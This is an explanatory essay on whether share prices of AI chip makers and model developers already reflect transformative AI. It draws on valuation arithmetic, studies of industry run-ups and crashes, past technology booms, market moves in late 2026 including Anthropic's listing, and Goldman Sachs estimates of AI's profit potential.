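# Do Share Prices Reflect the Economic Impact of Transformative AI?

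## What it means for a share price to include advanced AI

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, and its price depends on how large people expect those profits to be. For companies that build artificial intelligence, or sell the chips and data centres it runs on, reasonable expectations vary widely. Some investors and economists think AI shares are overpriced, because people who bought late in past technology booms often lost money. Others think they may still be underpriced, because few buyers have considered transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economic growth, or the risk of human extinction, on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

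Michael Dickens, who writes about investing and philanthropy, was uncertain whether AI shares are overpriced. In a comment on "Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble", a post by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, he argued that the best case for overpricing sets aside how AI works and looks only at how markets have behaved before. AI shares looked overpriced to him based on five historical patterns, which he recalled from memory. But when he considered the technology, investors did not seem to him to have grasped how much artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) would matter.

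### A price as a sum of expected payments

Analysts value a share by its present value, meaning what its future payments are worth today. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because today's dollar can earn interest in the meantime and next year's dollar may never arrive. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst marks future payments down. It has two parts: the return on a safe government bond, and the equity risk premium, the extra yearly return investors require for holding shares instead. With C for the cash that shareholders can expect in each year and r for the discount rate, the value is

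V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

The cash in this sum is what remains after a company has paid for its buildings and machines. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of whether AI shares are in a bubble, points out that a data-centre owner must subtract the cost of chips, power and cooling, while a model developer must subtract the cost of running its models and allow for rivals and departing customers. Two companies whose revenue grows equally fast can therefore be worth very different amounts.

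Suppose a share makes a single payment ten years from now, which will be $200 if AI brings the company large profits and $80 otherwise. At a discount rate of 8% a year, those payments are worth about $93 and $37 today. If investors put the chance of the $200 payment at 25%, the fair price is a quarter of $93 plus three quarters of $37, or about $51.

At $51 the AI outcome is priced in, meaning that the price already reflects it, weighted by its probability and discounted for time and risk. Investors give the good outcome one chance in four. Someone who feels sure of it will think the share should be closer to $93, but they disagree with investors about the probability, and the gap doesn't show that investors have ignored AI. The same calculation can be run backwards, from a price to the probability that would make it fair. The share will eventually turn out to have been worth either $93 or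 $37, and neither result would show that $51 was a mistake.

A change in the discount rate can move the share price without any news about AI. If the rate rises from 8% to 10%, the share's value falls from $51 to $42 with the odds unchanged.

### Inside view and outside view

Dickens's two opinions come from two ways of forecasting. An inside view is based on the details of the case, which here are what AI can do, how quickly it is improving and what customers pay for it. An outside view is based instead on how similar past cases turned out. It starts from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a chosen group of past cases.

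AI shares can be compared with many groups of past cases, and two of the obvious ones lead to different conclusions. One group contains all the occasions on which somebody thought they knew better than the market. Most such people do not beat it for long, which suggests that markets are usually right and an investor should trust the price. Another group contains popular, expensive shares in the middle of a technology boom. Booms usually disappoint, which suggests that an investor should expect the price to be too high. Dickens relied on the record of booms. Someone who relied on the record of would-be market-beaters would tell both him and the AI enthusiasts to accept the market price.

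These two lessons conflict less than they seem to, because "usually" describes the most common outcome, while a fair price depends on the average across all outcomes. Suppose that out of ten booms, seven end with a loss of 40% and three with a gain of 130%. Someone who invested equally in all ten would still earn 11%. Real booms may follow a similar pattern. Wang and Chen cite work by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a sharp rise in an industry's shares predicts a higher chance of a crash but not necessarily a lower average return. So a high chance of a crash in AI shares would not by itself make them a bad investment.

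An inside view can also mislead. People who bought railway or internet shares at the top had detailed and partly correct stories about the technology too. Its advantage over the record of past booms is that it can take account of how a case differs from earlier ones. If AI can eventually do most of the work that people do, canals, railways and websites may be a poor guide to it.

### Testing whether a price is wrong

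The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices reflect available information, so beating the market reliably is very hard. Competition among investors is supposed to keep prices in line with that information. If public facts showed that a share selling at $80 was worth $100, investors would bid for it until the gap closed. Under the hypothesis, prices can still look badly wrong in hindsight, as long as nobody could have predicted whether they were too high or too low.

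There are good reasons to doubt the strict version. Wang and Chen recount an argument by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that if prices already contained all information, nobody would earn anything by gathering it, and so it would not reach prices. They also describe research on what stops pessimists from correcting a price. Betting against a share is risky and sometimes impossible, so the most optimistic buyers can end up setting the price. This could leave AI shares too expensive for years, but it doesn't support the claim that they are too cheap, since anyone who thinks so can buy them.

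The hypothesis is hard to test, as Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with it, has long insisted. To judge whether a price is too high, an analyst must compare it with a fair value estimated from a model of future profits and the return investors require. If the price differs from that estimate, either the price or the model may be wrong. Every test for mispricing is therefore also a test of the model. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem.

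The invented share trades at $51. An analyst whose model leaves out advanced AI calculates a fair value of $37 and reports that the share is 38% too expensive. A second analyst, who gives the good outcome a 40% chance, calculates $59 and reports that the share is 14% too cheap. Each has found a gap between the price and a model, but the price alone isn't enough to tell whose model is better. This problem applies equally to claims that investors underrate AI and claims that there is a bubble.

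Wang and Chen propose measuring the gap between a share's price and its modelled value by subtracting the logarithm of the modelled value from the logarithm of the price. They accept that a wide gap proves little on its own, but argue that it is better evidence of trouble if it persists and grows while prices accelerate, sentiment becomes extreme and revenue stays weak. Combining the clues this way seems right, though each one depends on assumptions. For example, whether revenue counts as weak depends on how much revenue the analyst expects.

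Calling a share price a bubble also requires a model, because a bubble is a price above what reasonable expectations of future payments justify, usually followed by a large fall. A fast rise alone does not qualify, since expectations may have risen just as fast for good reasons. In the textbook account that Wang and Chen set out, the price is the sum of a fundamental part and a bubble part, and a rational person will hold the bubble part as long as it is expected to earn the required return. Suppose the bubble part is $40, the required return is 8%, and there is a 10% chance each year that the bubble part vanishes. Its expected value next year has to be $43.20, so it must reach $48 if it survives. A bubble like this grows by 20% a year until it collapses, and its price chart would be hard to tell from that of a company whose prospects kept improving.

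### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about AI shares often slide between four questions:

1. Will AI be transformative?
2. Do investors expect it to be?
3. Will companies with listed shares keep the profits?
4. Are their shares a good purchase at today's price?

Whether AI will transform the economy is a separate question from whether publicly traded companies will profit from it, and from whether their shares are worth buying at the current price. The internet changed the economy, but many internet companies of the late 1990s were worth far less than people paid for them. Someone certain that AI will be transformative might decline to buy because everyone else is certain too and the price already reflects it. Competition might also push down the prices AI companies charge until most of the benefit goes to their customers. Some of the profit may go to companies whose shares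 the public cannot buy, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Conversely, someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely should still buy if shares are priced as if it were impossible.

How much of the profit from AI a company keeps depends on what kind of company it is. Wang and Chen divide the industry into layers, from chips through cloud computing and data centres to models and applications. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter of its 2027 financial year, so a large part of its value rested on existing sales. Start-ups selling applications had thin profits and many imitators. Wang and Chen concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some of its layers. Their paper reviews other people's evidence and proposes tests, so this conclusion is a considered judgement rather than a measurement. It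 also came before the large price falls of that autumn.

### Prices in December 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index weighted towards technology, fell 5.5% to 24,315. That left it about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*). The PHLX index of chip shares lost about a quarter of its value over October and November. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that it had not fallen by more than a tenth in two successive months since 2008. The chip index recovered to above 10,000 points in early December, then lost 6.4% the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). The Nasdaq closed that day, 4 December, at 24,187, slightly below its 5 November level.

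Investors gave several reasons for the falls in AI shares. In November, Reuters reported worries about how companies were financing AI, the returns on their spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. The December fall followed news that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia fell 7.8% the same day. It was late with its quarterly accounts, and senators had just questioned its chief executive about chips that may have reached China. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported a more basic doubt about whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on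 chips and data centres.

Most of these are worries about who will make money and when. An investor could share all of them and still believe that AI will transform the economy within twenty years. The fall in prices is therefore weak evidence about whether investors expect transformative AI, and even weaker evidence about whether it will arrive.

Interest rates are another possible explanation, but they cannot explain what happened on 4 December. The US government was paying about 5% a year to borrow for ten years, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its own rate the following week. High rates lower the present value of distant profits, which affects AI companies more than most because more of their expected profits are far in the future. But on 4 December the ten-year yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02%, which on its own should have raised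 share prices. Technology shares fell by 3.8%, while most others did better. Either investors had lowered their forecasts of AI profits, or they wanted a larger premium for bearing the risk.

In early November 2026, the US stock market as a whole was not unusually expensive relative to expected profits. The forward price-earnings ratio divides a company's share price by the profit per share that analysts forecast for the next twelve months. For the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, this ratio was 17.7 on 5 November, compared with averages of 19.8 over five years and 19.1 over ten, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). Profit forecasts had risen much faster than share prices that year. By 21 October, forecast profits were up 31% and the index was up 13.3%, according to Yardeni Research figures cited in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31%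 as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026).

This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the whole market a bubble because it has gone up, but it depends on the profit forecasts being right. Analysts' forecasts for the year ahead tend to be too high, as MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) pointed out. AI adds another problem, because part of the forecast profit belongs to chip makers, whose sales come from other companies' spending on data centres. If that spending falls, their profits will fall too, and the true ratio will have been higher than 17.7.

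The S&P 500 also leaves out the company whose share price depends most directly on advanced AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. At that price, the whole company was worth $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), more than any previous listing, and seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia and Google, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The listing also gave investors their first chance to buy shares in a leading AI developer that doesn't also run a search engine or rocket business.

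Anthropic's share price has moved sharply since then. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week and were back at $106.45 by 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they rose by more than 4% to a new record while chip shares were tumbling, as the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). The close was roughly $126, based on a price quoted earlier in that session by the Chinese financial outlet 第一财经 in *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026), which would value the company at nearly $2.3 trillion.

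A rise of 70% in under two weeks does not necessarily mean that either price was unreasonable, because present value is very sensitive to assumptions about growth when most of the cash lies far ahead. If a company's cash will grow at a steady rate for ever, its value is next year's cash divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 5%, the share is worth 33 times next year's cash; with growth of 6%, it is worth 50 times. Nobody can estimate long-run growth to within one percentage point, yet that difference raises the price by half. The contrast with chip shares on 4 December is more informative than the size of the rise, because investors that day marked down AI's suppliers and marked up one of its developers. This suggests that they were revising their view of which companies will keep the profits more than their view of AI itself.

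Anthropic has no useful price-earnings ratio because it has no earnings. Oreskovic reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, most of it from the required accounting for convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. Revenue over the same months was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The offer price valued the company at about 34 times a year's revenue at that pace. Nvidia, worth $3.6 trillion in November, was selling for about 11 times its annualized revenue in the quarter that Wang and Chen describe. Anthropic has also promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and shareholders will receive cash only after it pays those bills.

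At the S&P 500's price-to-earnings ratio of 17.7, a company worth $2.3 trillion would make about $130 billion of profit a year. If Anthropic takes five years to reach a similar ratio, and its shareholders want a return of 10% a year in the meantime, it would need a yearly profit of a little over $200 billion, more than four times its present yearly revenue.

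## The case from market history that AI shares are overpriced

Dickens based his case for overpricing on five observations. Expensive shares tend to return little. The most valuable company in the market tends to lag afterwards. Nvidia made up a larger part of the world's stock market than any company before it. Investors expect fast growth to last longer than it does. Shares that have done very well for three to five years tend to trail the market afterwards.

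Dickens described the five patterns as perspectives on one phenomenon, so they should not count as five independent pieces of evidence. A company whose profits have grown quickly will usually have a rising share price, a high price-earnings ratio and a growing weight in the market. Finding all five patterns in Nvidia is therefore only slightly more informative than finding two. Dickens also expected to have some details wrong, and published studies support some of his patterns much better than others.

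### Expensive shares and very large companies

Dickens put the price-earnings ratio of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of US technology companies that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's owner Alphabet, at 32. He guessed that companies this expensive had later returned between 0% and 3% a year. Chan and Lakonishok, in *Value and Growth Investing*, cite a 1977 study by Sanjoy Basu, who found that shares with low price-earnings ratios later returned more on average than shares with high ones. They report that academics now generally agree that cheap shares have outperformed expensive, fast-growing ones. But exceptions can last for years. Large US growth shares returned an average of 28.3% a year in the five years to 1998, according to Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok in *New Paradigm*.

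Historical growth rates give a rough check on Dickens's guess. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) covers US companies between 1951 and 1998. It uses the example of a share that sells for 100 times its forecast profit, with the ratio falling to 20 over ten years. For investors to earn 10% a year, profits would have to grow by 29.2% a year, which only about one company in twenty achieved. With a starting ratio of 32, profits would have to grow by 15.3% a year, which between a tenth and a quarter of large companies achieved. If profits instead grew by 9.3% a year, the median for large companies with dividends reinvested, an investor who bought at 32 times forecast profit would earn about 4% a year. That is a poor return, though a little better than Dickens guessed, and it depends on the ratio falling to 20.

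The evidence on the largest companies points the same way. Robert Arnott and Lillian Wu, in *The Winners Curse* (2012), found that the most valuable company in an industry usually lagged the rest of its industry in the following years. One likely reason is that very large companies have less room to grow. In Chan and colleagues' data, the fastest-growing tenth of all companies increased profits by more than 20.4% a year over ten years, while the fastest-growing tenth of large companies increased them by more than 16.6%.

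Nvidia has followed this pattern so far. It first became the world's most valuable company in June 2024, when it was worth about $3.3 trillion. It passed $5 trillion in October 2025, but by November 2026 it had fallen to $3.6 trillion, about 8% above its June 2024 value. The Nasdaq Composite rose by more than a third over the same period.

Of the five patterns, record concentration is the weakest evidence that AI shares are overpriced. Dickens argued that when something goes outside its historical range, the price is generally unsustainable. But no earlier company had reached Nvidia's share of the world market, so there is no base rate for what happens next. Concentration makes an index fund riskier, because more of its value depends on one company, but it doesn't show that the company's shares are overpriced.

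### How long fast growth lasts

The best-supported claim is that investors expect too much growth. Fast profit growth rarely lasts, but investors pay for shares as if it will.

Chan and colleagues tested the first part by counting streaks. Half of all companies grow faster than the median in any one year, so if growth were a coin toss, one company in 32, or 3.1%, would do so five years in a row. The researchers compared such figures with the actual rates among an average of about 2,900 companies a year.

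| Companies that beat the median every year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Profit growth, all companies | 12.2% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Profit growth, technology companies | 13.5% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Sales growth, all companies | 16.9% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Sales growth, technology companies | 19.1% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

Long streaks of profit growth were about as common as chance would produce, and a good record did little to predict later growth. Of the companies that had beaten the median for three years running and survived another three, 12.5% beat it in each of the next three, exactly the proportion expected by chance. This test found even less persistence than Dickens remembered. He recalled that companies with three excellent years tend to have merely above-average growth in the next three.

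By contrast, companies whose sales grew quickly kept it up for five years about twice as often as chance would predict, and technology companies did better still. But Chan and colleagues point out that a company can raise its sales by cutting prices or expanding into new markets while its profit margins shrink. Much of the enthusiasm about AI developers rests on revenue. Anthropic's rapid sales growth is a good reason to expect more revenue, but a much weaker reason to expect a long run of rising profits.

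Short-lived growth would not harm shareholders if they had expected it to fade. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, tested whether they had. Every December from 1981 to 2015, they sorted US shares by how fast analysts expected each company's profits to grow over the next three to five years. The tenth of shares with the highest forecasts returned 3% in the following year, and the tenth with the lowest returned 15%. Rafael La Porta, a co-author, had earlier found a wider gap of 20 percentage points for 1982 to 1991.

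Forecasting errors seem to explain much of this gap. At the companies with the highest forecasts, profit per share rose from 16 cents to 21 cents over three years, while the forecasts had implied 70 cents. Their shares also did poorly around the days they announced results, which suggests that investors had shared the analysts' optimism.

Bordalo and colleagues explain the errors by comparing analysts with a doctor who reads a positive test for a rare disease. The result does make the disease more likely, but the doctor forgets how rare it is and becomes too sure. Similarly, a burst of profit growth raises the chance that a company is the next Google, but analysts overestimate that chance. The researchers estimate that forecasts move about twice as far as the news justifies. They also found that the rare exceptional companies were concentrated in the group with the highest forecasts, though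 there were fewer of them than the analysts expected.

This result applies to some AI companies better than others. The companies with the highest forecasts had been listed for about seven years on average, nearly a third of them were losing money, and most were small. Anthropic is also young and losing money, but it isn't small. Nvidia has little in common with these companies, since it has been listed for decades and makes large profits. The gap in returns also stops being statistically significant after controlling for profitability, so part of the lesson may be to avoid companies that don't make money.

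Dickens's last pattern, that winners revert, is true but smaller than it sounds. In the classic study, *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* (1985), Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler followed shares on the New York Stock Exchange from 1926 to 1982. Shares that had done worst over several years beat the market by about 20% over the next three, while those that had done best lagged it by only about 5%. A shortfall of 5% over three years would be a weak argument for selling AI shares.

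### What happens after a sharp rise

AI shares have risen together, and the best evidence on whole industries comes from *Bubbles for Fama*, in which Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested Eugene Fama's claim that nobody can identify a bubble in advance. They divided the US stock market into 48 industries and searched prices from 1926 to 2014 for run-ups, which they defined as a gain of at least 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and after subtracting the market's return. To exclude recoveries from slumps, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from a peak, beginning and ending within two years of the date the run-up first met the definition.

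The study found 40 run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash. An ordinary industry has a 14% chance of crashing in any two years, so a crash was nearly four times as likely after a run-up. The chance of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, from 20% after a gain of 50% to 80% after a gain of 150%, although only 15 cases were that extreme. Results abroad were similar, with 53 of 107 run-ups in 31 countries ending in a crash.

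Average returns were nevertheless no worse than the market's. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% over two years and the 19 that didn't gained 46%, so the average return was about zero, as was the market's. Health care was one of the industries that didn't crash. Its shares doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. Even the industries that crashed usually kept rising for about six months first, gaining 30%. An investor who correctly identified a bubble and immediately bet against it could have lost a lot of money before the crash.

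Greenwood and colleagues conclude that Fama was mostly right about average returns. Investors who moved from the booming industry into other shares gained nothing on average. But those who moved into cash came out ahead, because the market as a whole returned ten percentage points less than safe short-term government debt in the two years after a run-up. After the 15 largest run-ups, the booming industries also did worse than the market, by about 10% over two years.

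The study counts software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment as four run-ups in the late 1990s, though all belonged to the dot-com boom. The researchers allow for this in their statistics, but their evidence still comes from a small number of separate episodes.

They also found that run-ups were more likely to crash when prices had accelerated, when volatility had increased, when many companies had issued new shares, when the youngest companies had risen most and when the whole market was expensive. In the US data, heavy trading did not help predict a crash. Nor did sales growth, because sales had grown quickly in nearly all the run-ups. Many industries that crashed had real and rapidly growing revenue, which weakens the common defence of AI shares that such revenue sets AI companies apart from those of earlier bubbles.

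These signs are mixed for AI in late 2026. The large daily swings in Anthropic's share price look like a warning. So does its record sale of shares, although the study measures how many companies in an industry issue shares, so one enormous sale counts only once. The S&P 500's moderate price-earnings ratio in November was a reassuring sign. The chip index fell by about a quarter in the autumn, well short of the 40% fall that the study calls a crash.

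### What past technology booms delivered

The United States had 23 miles of railway in 1830 and 2,808 by 1840, but few people could be sure that railways would dominate transport. Canals were cheaper and still carried most of the country's freight in the late 1840s. Pástor and Veronesi (2009) recount in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that railways did come to dominate, yet US railway shares fell further than other shares before and during 1857, just as the network was expanding west of the Mississippi.

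The boom of the 1920s came with electric power and the spread of the car. Both eventually lived up to expectations, but electricity took a long time to raise productivity because factories had to reorganize around it, a delay that Wang and Chen offer as a precedent for AI. Share prices rose before those gains arrived. Greenwood and colleagues identified run-ups in the late 1920s in the shares of carmakers, chemical companies, electrical manufacturers and utilities. In the three years after the 1929 peak, US share prices fell by about 80%, adjusted for inflation.

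The internet also spread about as fast as its enthusiasts had hoped. The number of web servers rose from about 23,000 in 1995 to 30 million in 2001 and 65 million in 2005. US productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. But the Nasdaq Composite climbed from 1,114 in August 1996 to 5,049 in March 2000 and was back at 1,114 by October 2002.

These figures are for people who bought at the top, and most shareholders didn't. Somebody who bought the Nasdaq index in August 1996 would have made nothing in six years, but by December 2026 would have earned nearly 11% a year before dividends. Somebody who bought at the peak in March 2000 would have earned about 6% a year. Both owned a share of the same technology but paid different prices for it. Even the 6% overstates how well the companies of 2000 did, because the index dropped those that failed and added newcomers such as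 Google. An investor who had picked a few internet shares at the peak and kept them could easily have lost nearly everything.

Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran describe one way investors can be right about a technology and still pay too much, which they call the big market delusion. When a large new market appears, investors value each company as if it will be one of the winners. Each price may look reasonable on its own, but the companies are competing for the same customers and cannot all win.

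Suppose five companies with equal chances are competing for a market worth $500 billion today to the winner. A fair price for each company is $100 billion. If each company's shareholders believe its chance is two in five, each company will sell for $200 billion and the group for $1 trillion, twice what the prize is worth. No group of shareholders is wildly optimistic, and the error appears only when someone adds up the prices, as Goldman Sachs has tried to do for AI.

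This argument seems to fit AI developers well, since they sell similar products to the same customers. It works less well across the whole industry, because chip makers, cloud companies and developers can all do well together if total demand is large enough. It also depends on knowing how large the market will be. If the winner turned out to be worth $1 trillion, the prices in the example would be fair. Someone who expects transformative AI will think that the usual estimates of the market are far too low. (Overpriced shares may also do some good by paying for useful construction, as the economist Ricardo Caballero has modelled, but that is little comfort to the people who bought them.)

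### Why uncertainty can justify a high price

The strongest reply to the historical case comes from the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004), they argue that there was not necessarily a bubble, because analysts who called internet shares overpriced had left out the effect of uncertainty. A company's shares are worth more when nobody knows how fast it will grow than when it is certain to grow at the same average rate.

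This follows from valuing a share as next year's cash divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. If the discount rate is 10% and growth is certain to be 5%, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20 times next year's cash. If growth is instead equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the share is worth 14.3 times next year's cash in the slow case and 33.3 times in the fast case, an average of 23.8. Expected growth is still 5%, but the fair price is 19% higher.

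The price rises because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away. A wider range of possible growth rates has a much larger effect. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) calculates a multiple of 55.6 when growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. If the odds of 9% growth fall to 40%, the multiple drops to 46.7. Uncertainty can therefore explain both why prices are high and why they are volatile, since a small change in the odds changes the price a lot.

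Pástor and Veronesi apply the same idea to the Nasdaq at its peak, with a more realistic model based on companies' profits and the book value of their assets. They calculate how uncertain investors would have had to be to make the prices fair. The required uncertainty was high but not absurd, because it would also produce price swings close to those at the time. Uncertainty raises prices most when investors demand little extra return for holding shares, as many economists think was true in the late 1990s. Pástor and Veronesi argue that irrationality isn't needed to explain the prices, though they don't claim that investors were fully rational.

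The arithmetic is correct, but the size of the effect depends on how long the difference in growth lasts. In the example with 1% or 9%, almost all the extra value comes from the chance that a company grows by 9% a year for ever. If growth is instead 1% or 9% for ten years and 5% after that, the average multiple is about 20.8, barely above the 20 for certain growth. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, unusual profitability fades with a half-life of 50 years unless competitors suddenly arrive and end it. Chan and colleagues found that unusually fast profit growth hardly persists. Profitability and profit growth are different measures, so this finding doesn't strictly contradict the model. Still, anyone who uses uncertainty to justify a high price has to believe that a few companies will keep a large advantage for decades.

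Whether that is plausible for AI depends on competition. A developer whose models helped build better models might keep its lead for a long time. But if rivals can match each new model within months, any one company has a narrower range of long-run outcomes, and uncertainty justifies much less of its price.

### A boom and crash without irrational investors

High uncertainty can explain why fair prices are high, but not why they so often collapse after a technology succeeds. Pástor and Veronesi (2009) offer an explanation. In their model, most of the economy uses an old technology, and a few small companies try a new one. Nobody knows whether the new technology is better, so everyone learns from the small companies' results. If the technology looks good enough after some years, the rest of the economy adopts it.

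At first, the new technology's success or failure has almost no effect on people's total wealth. Investors can spread the risk by holding many other shares, so they don't demand a higher return for bearing it. As good results come in, expected profits rise and so do the technology's share prices. But good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. A disappointment would then hurt everyone at once, and investors cannot avoid that risk by holding other shares. They demand a higher return, so they discount future profits at a higher rate and share prices fall.

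Suppose investors discount a share's cash flows at 8%, and good news raises expected growth from 5% to 6%. The share's price rises from 33 to 50 times next year's cash flow. If the technology then becomes so important that investors require a return of 11%, the price falls to 20 times next year's cash flow, even though expected growth is still 6%.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of such an economy. The new technology was widely adopted in only about 2% of them, and in those the new companies' shares typically rose and then fell, like a bubble. Investors in the model never expected a fall. Before the outcome was known, they expected a fair return, and on average across all 50,000 histories they earned it. The rise and fall appears only when someone looks back at just the technologies that succeeded.

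They then compared the model with the dot-com years. It predicts that technology shares will become more sensitive to the rest of the market as adoption approaches, and this happened. In 1997, the Nasdaq tended to move by about 1% when the broader market moved by 1%. By mid-2002, it tended to move by about 2%. Railway shares also became more sensitive to the market in the 1850s. The model fits the size of the crash less well. In their simulation of the internet, the value of the new companies rises fivefold on average and then halves, whereas the Nasdaq lost 78% of its value. Individual simulated histories vary a good deal around that average, so a larger fall is possible. But many internet companies ran out of money, and higher discount rates are not the most natural explanation for that.

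Advisor Perspectives predicted from this work that AI shares will become cheaper relative to profits as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Something like this happened to the S&P 500 in 2026, when profit forecasts rose much faster than prices. The fall on 4 December fits the theory less well, though one day is not much evidence. A growing risk to the whole economy should have hurt most shares, not mainly technology ones.

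The model shows that a crash in AI shares would not prove they had been overpriced. This considerably weakens the historical case, much of which is a list of crashes. The model does not show, however, that AI shares are fairly priced.

### Choosing the comparison group

Lists of past technology booms suffer from the selection problem that Pástor and Veronesi describe. Historians write about railways and the internet because they changed the economy, and about 1929 and 2000 because prices collapsed. They write less about technologies that never spread, such as airships, or about industries whose share prices doubled and then kept rising. Greenwood and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their cases with a fixed rule before looking at what happened next. Their estimate that about half of large price run-ups end in a crash is therefore more reliable than the impression from histories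 of bubbles that nearly all do.

Even a forecast made with a fixed rule depends on which rule is chosen. Based on the record of ordinary industries, AI shares would have a 14% chance of crashing within two years. The chance is about 53% based on industries whose share prices had doubled, and 80% based on those whose prices had risen by 150%. The record of companies whose profits analysts expected to grow fastest suggests a return of about 3% a year, which is low but isn't a crash. AI companies belong to several of these groups at once, and none of the studies provides a way to combine the forecasts.

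The narrower groups resemble AI more closely but contain fewer cases. It is reasonable to rely on the findings that appear in every group. Analysts' forecasts for the most exciting companies have been much too high on average, and sharp price rises have made crashes more likely. It is much less clear that people who buy shares in a booming industry do worse than the market, and none of these studies provides a way to predict when prices will fall.

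Warnings about AI shares have held up very differently depending on when they were made. The investor Jeremy Grantham, who had warned about the dot-com bubble, wrote in March 2024 that AI had created a new one. The Nasdaq Composite was then at about 16,000. Even after the losses of autumn 2026 it was about 50% higher, so a reader who had sold in response would have missed that gain. The Bank of England warned in October 2025, when the index was at about 23,000, that the prices of AI-focused technology companies looked stretched. By early December 2026 the index had risen 5%, close to what cash would have earned.

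Neither outcome would show whether the warning was sound. If AI shares had an even chance of crashing, someone who said so would seem wrong half the time. The early warning could also still turn out well for those who followed it. If cash earned 4% a year after March 2024, a further fall of about a quarter in the Nasdaq would leave people who sold then no worse off than those who kept their shares.

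## The case that prices already count the profits AI is likely to bring

A second argument that AI shares are overpriced assumes that AI will make the economy more productive, and doesn't rely on comparisons with railways or the internet. An analyst estimates the present value of all the extra profit that AI could plausibly bring, then compares it with the rise in AI companies' market value. If the rise is larger, shareholders have already paid for the gains, and perhaps for more than the economy can deliver.

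### Adding up the possible profits

Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, made the best-known calculation of this kind in November 2025. According to *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (Lichtenberg, 2025), they started from estimates that AI could raise US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. Output and company earnings after those ten years would be roughly 15% higher than they would have been without AI.

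Shareholders would receive only part of this, because some of the extra output would go to workers as wages. Goldman estimated the long-term gain to the whole US economy at $20 trillion, according to Quartz's *Goldman Sachs says the AI gold rush has barely begun*. Goldman estimated the present value of the part going to owners of capital at $8 trillion, which suggests that they would get about two fifths. The plausible range was $5 trillion to $19 trillion, depending on how quickly companies adopt AI and how much it helps them. The estimate covers income over the next 10 to 15 years, according to investingLive (2025).

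A simplified version of the calculation, which discounts capital's share of each year's extra output to the present, comes out close to Goldman's figure. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. With 1.5 points of extra growth a year, output in the tenth year is $4.8 trillion higher, and capital's two fifths comes to $1.9 trillion. If the gain then stays level for two more years, and only those twelve years are counted, the total is worth $7.7 trillion today at a discount rate of 8%.

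Wilson and Chang compared Goldman's baseline estimate of $8 trillion with the rise in value of companies involved in AI. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, these companies had gained over $19 trillion, more than twice the baseline and equal to the top of Goldman's range. They included chip makers, the largest cloud companies and the three biggest private model developers, whose value had risen by almost $1 trillion. Chip companies and private developers alone, whose gains are the easiest to credit to AI, had added more than $8 trillion.

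A month earlier, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs and his colleagues had published "The AI Spending Boom Is Not Too Big", a note covered by Fortune (2025), in which they expected AI's gains to exceed the cost of the investment by a wide margin. This is compatible with the bank's later conclusion, because a data centre can be worth more than it cost to build and still be worth less than shareholders have paid for it.

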